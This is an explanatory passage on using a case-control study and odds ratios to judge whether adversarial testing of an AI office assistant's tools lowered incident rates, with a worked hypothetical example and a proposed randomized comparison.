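Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the office assistant has 20 incidents in a year, 12 involving the six tools that testers had attacked and eight involving the two they hadn't. Most incidents involved tested tools, which might suggest that testing them did little good.

The conclusion changes once the team looks at ordinary use. In a random sample of 1,000 calls without an incident, 950 went to the six attacked tools and only 50 to the other two. The team can compare the odds:

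(8 ÷ 12) ÷ (50 ÷ 950) = 12.7

Because incidents are rare, this means a call to an untested tool was about 13 times as likely to lead to an incident as a call to a tested one. With this design, which epidemiologists call a case-control study, the team doesn't have to code every ordinary run, but the sample of ordinary runs has to be random and cover the same period as the incidents. The registry has no such sample. For trajectory length, the Copilot session data provide the kind of record needed, but only for coding agents.

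A high ratio still wouldn't prove that the missing tests caused the difference. The two untested tools share files and pay invoices, so they might cause more incidents even if the team had tested them well. A company with many similar agents could choose at random which ones to test on those tools first, fix any problems it finds, and then compare their incident rates per call with those of the agents not yet tested. A lower rate among the tested agents would be direct evidence that the added testing and fixes helped.
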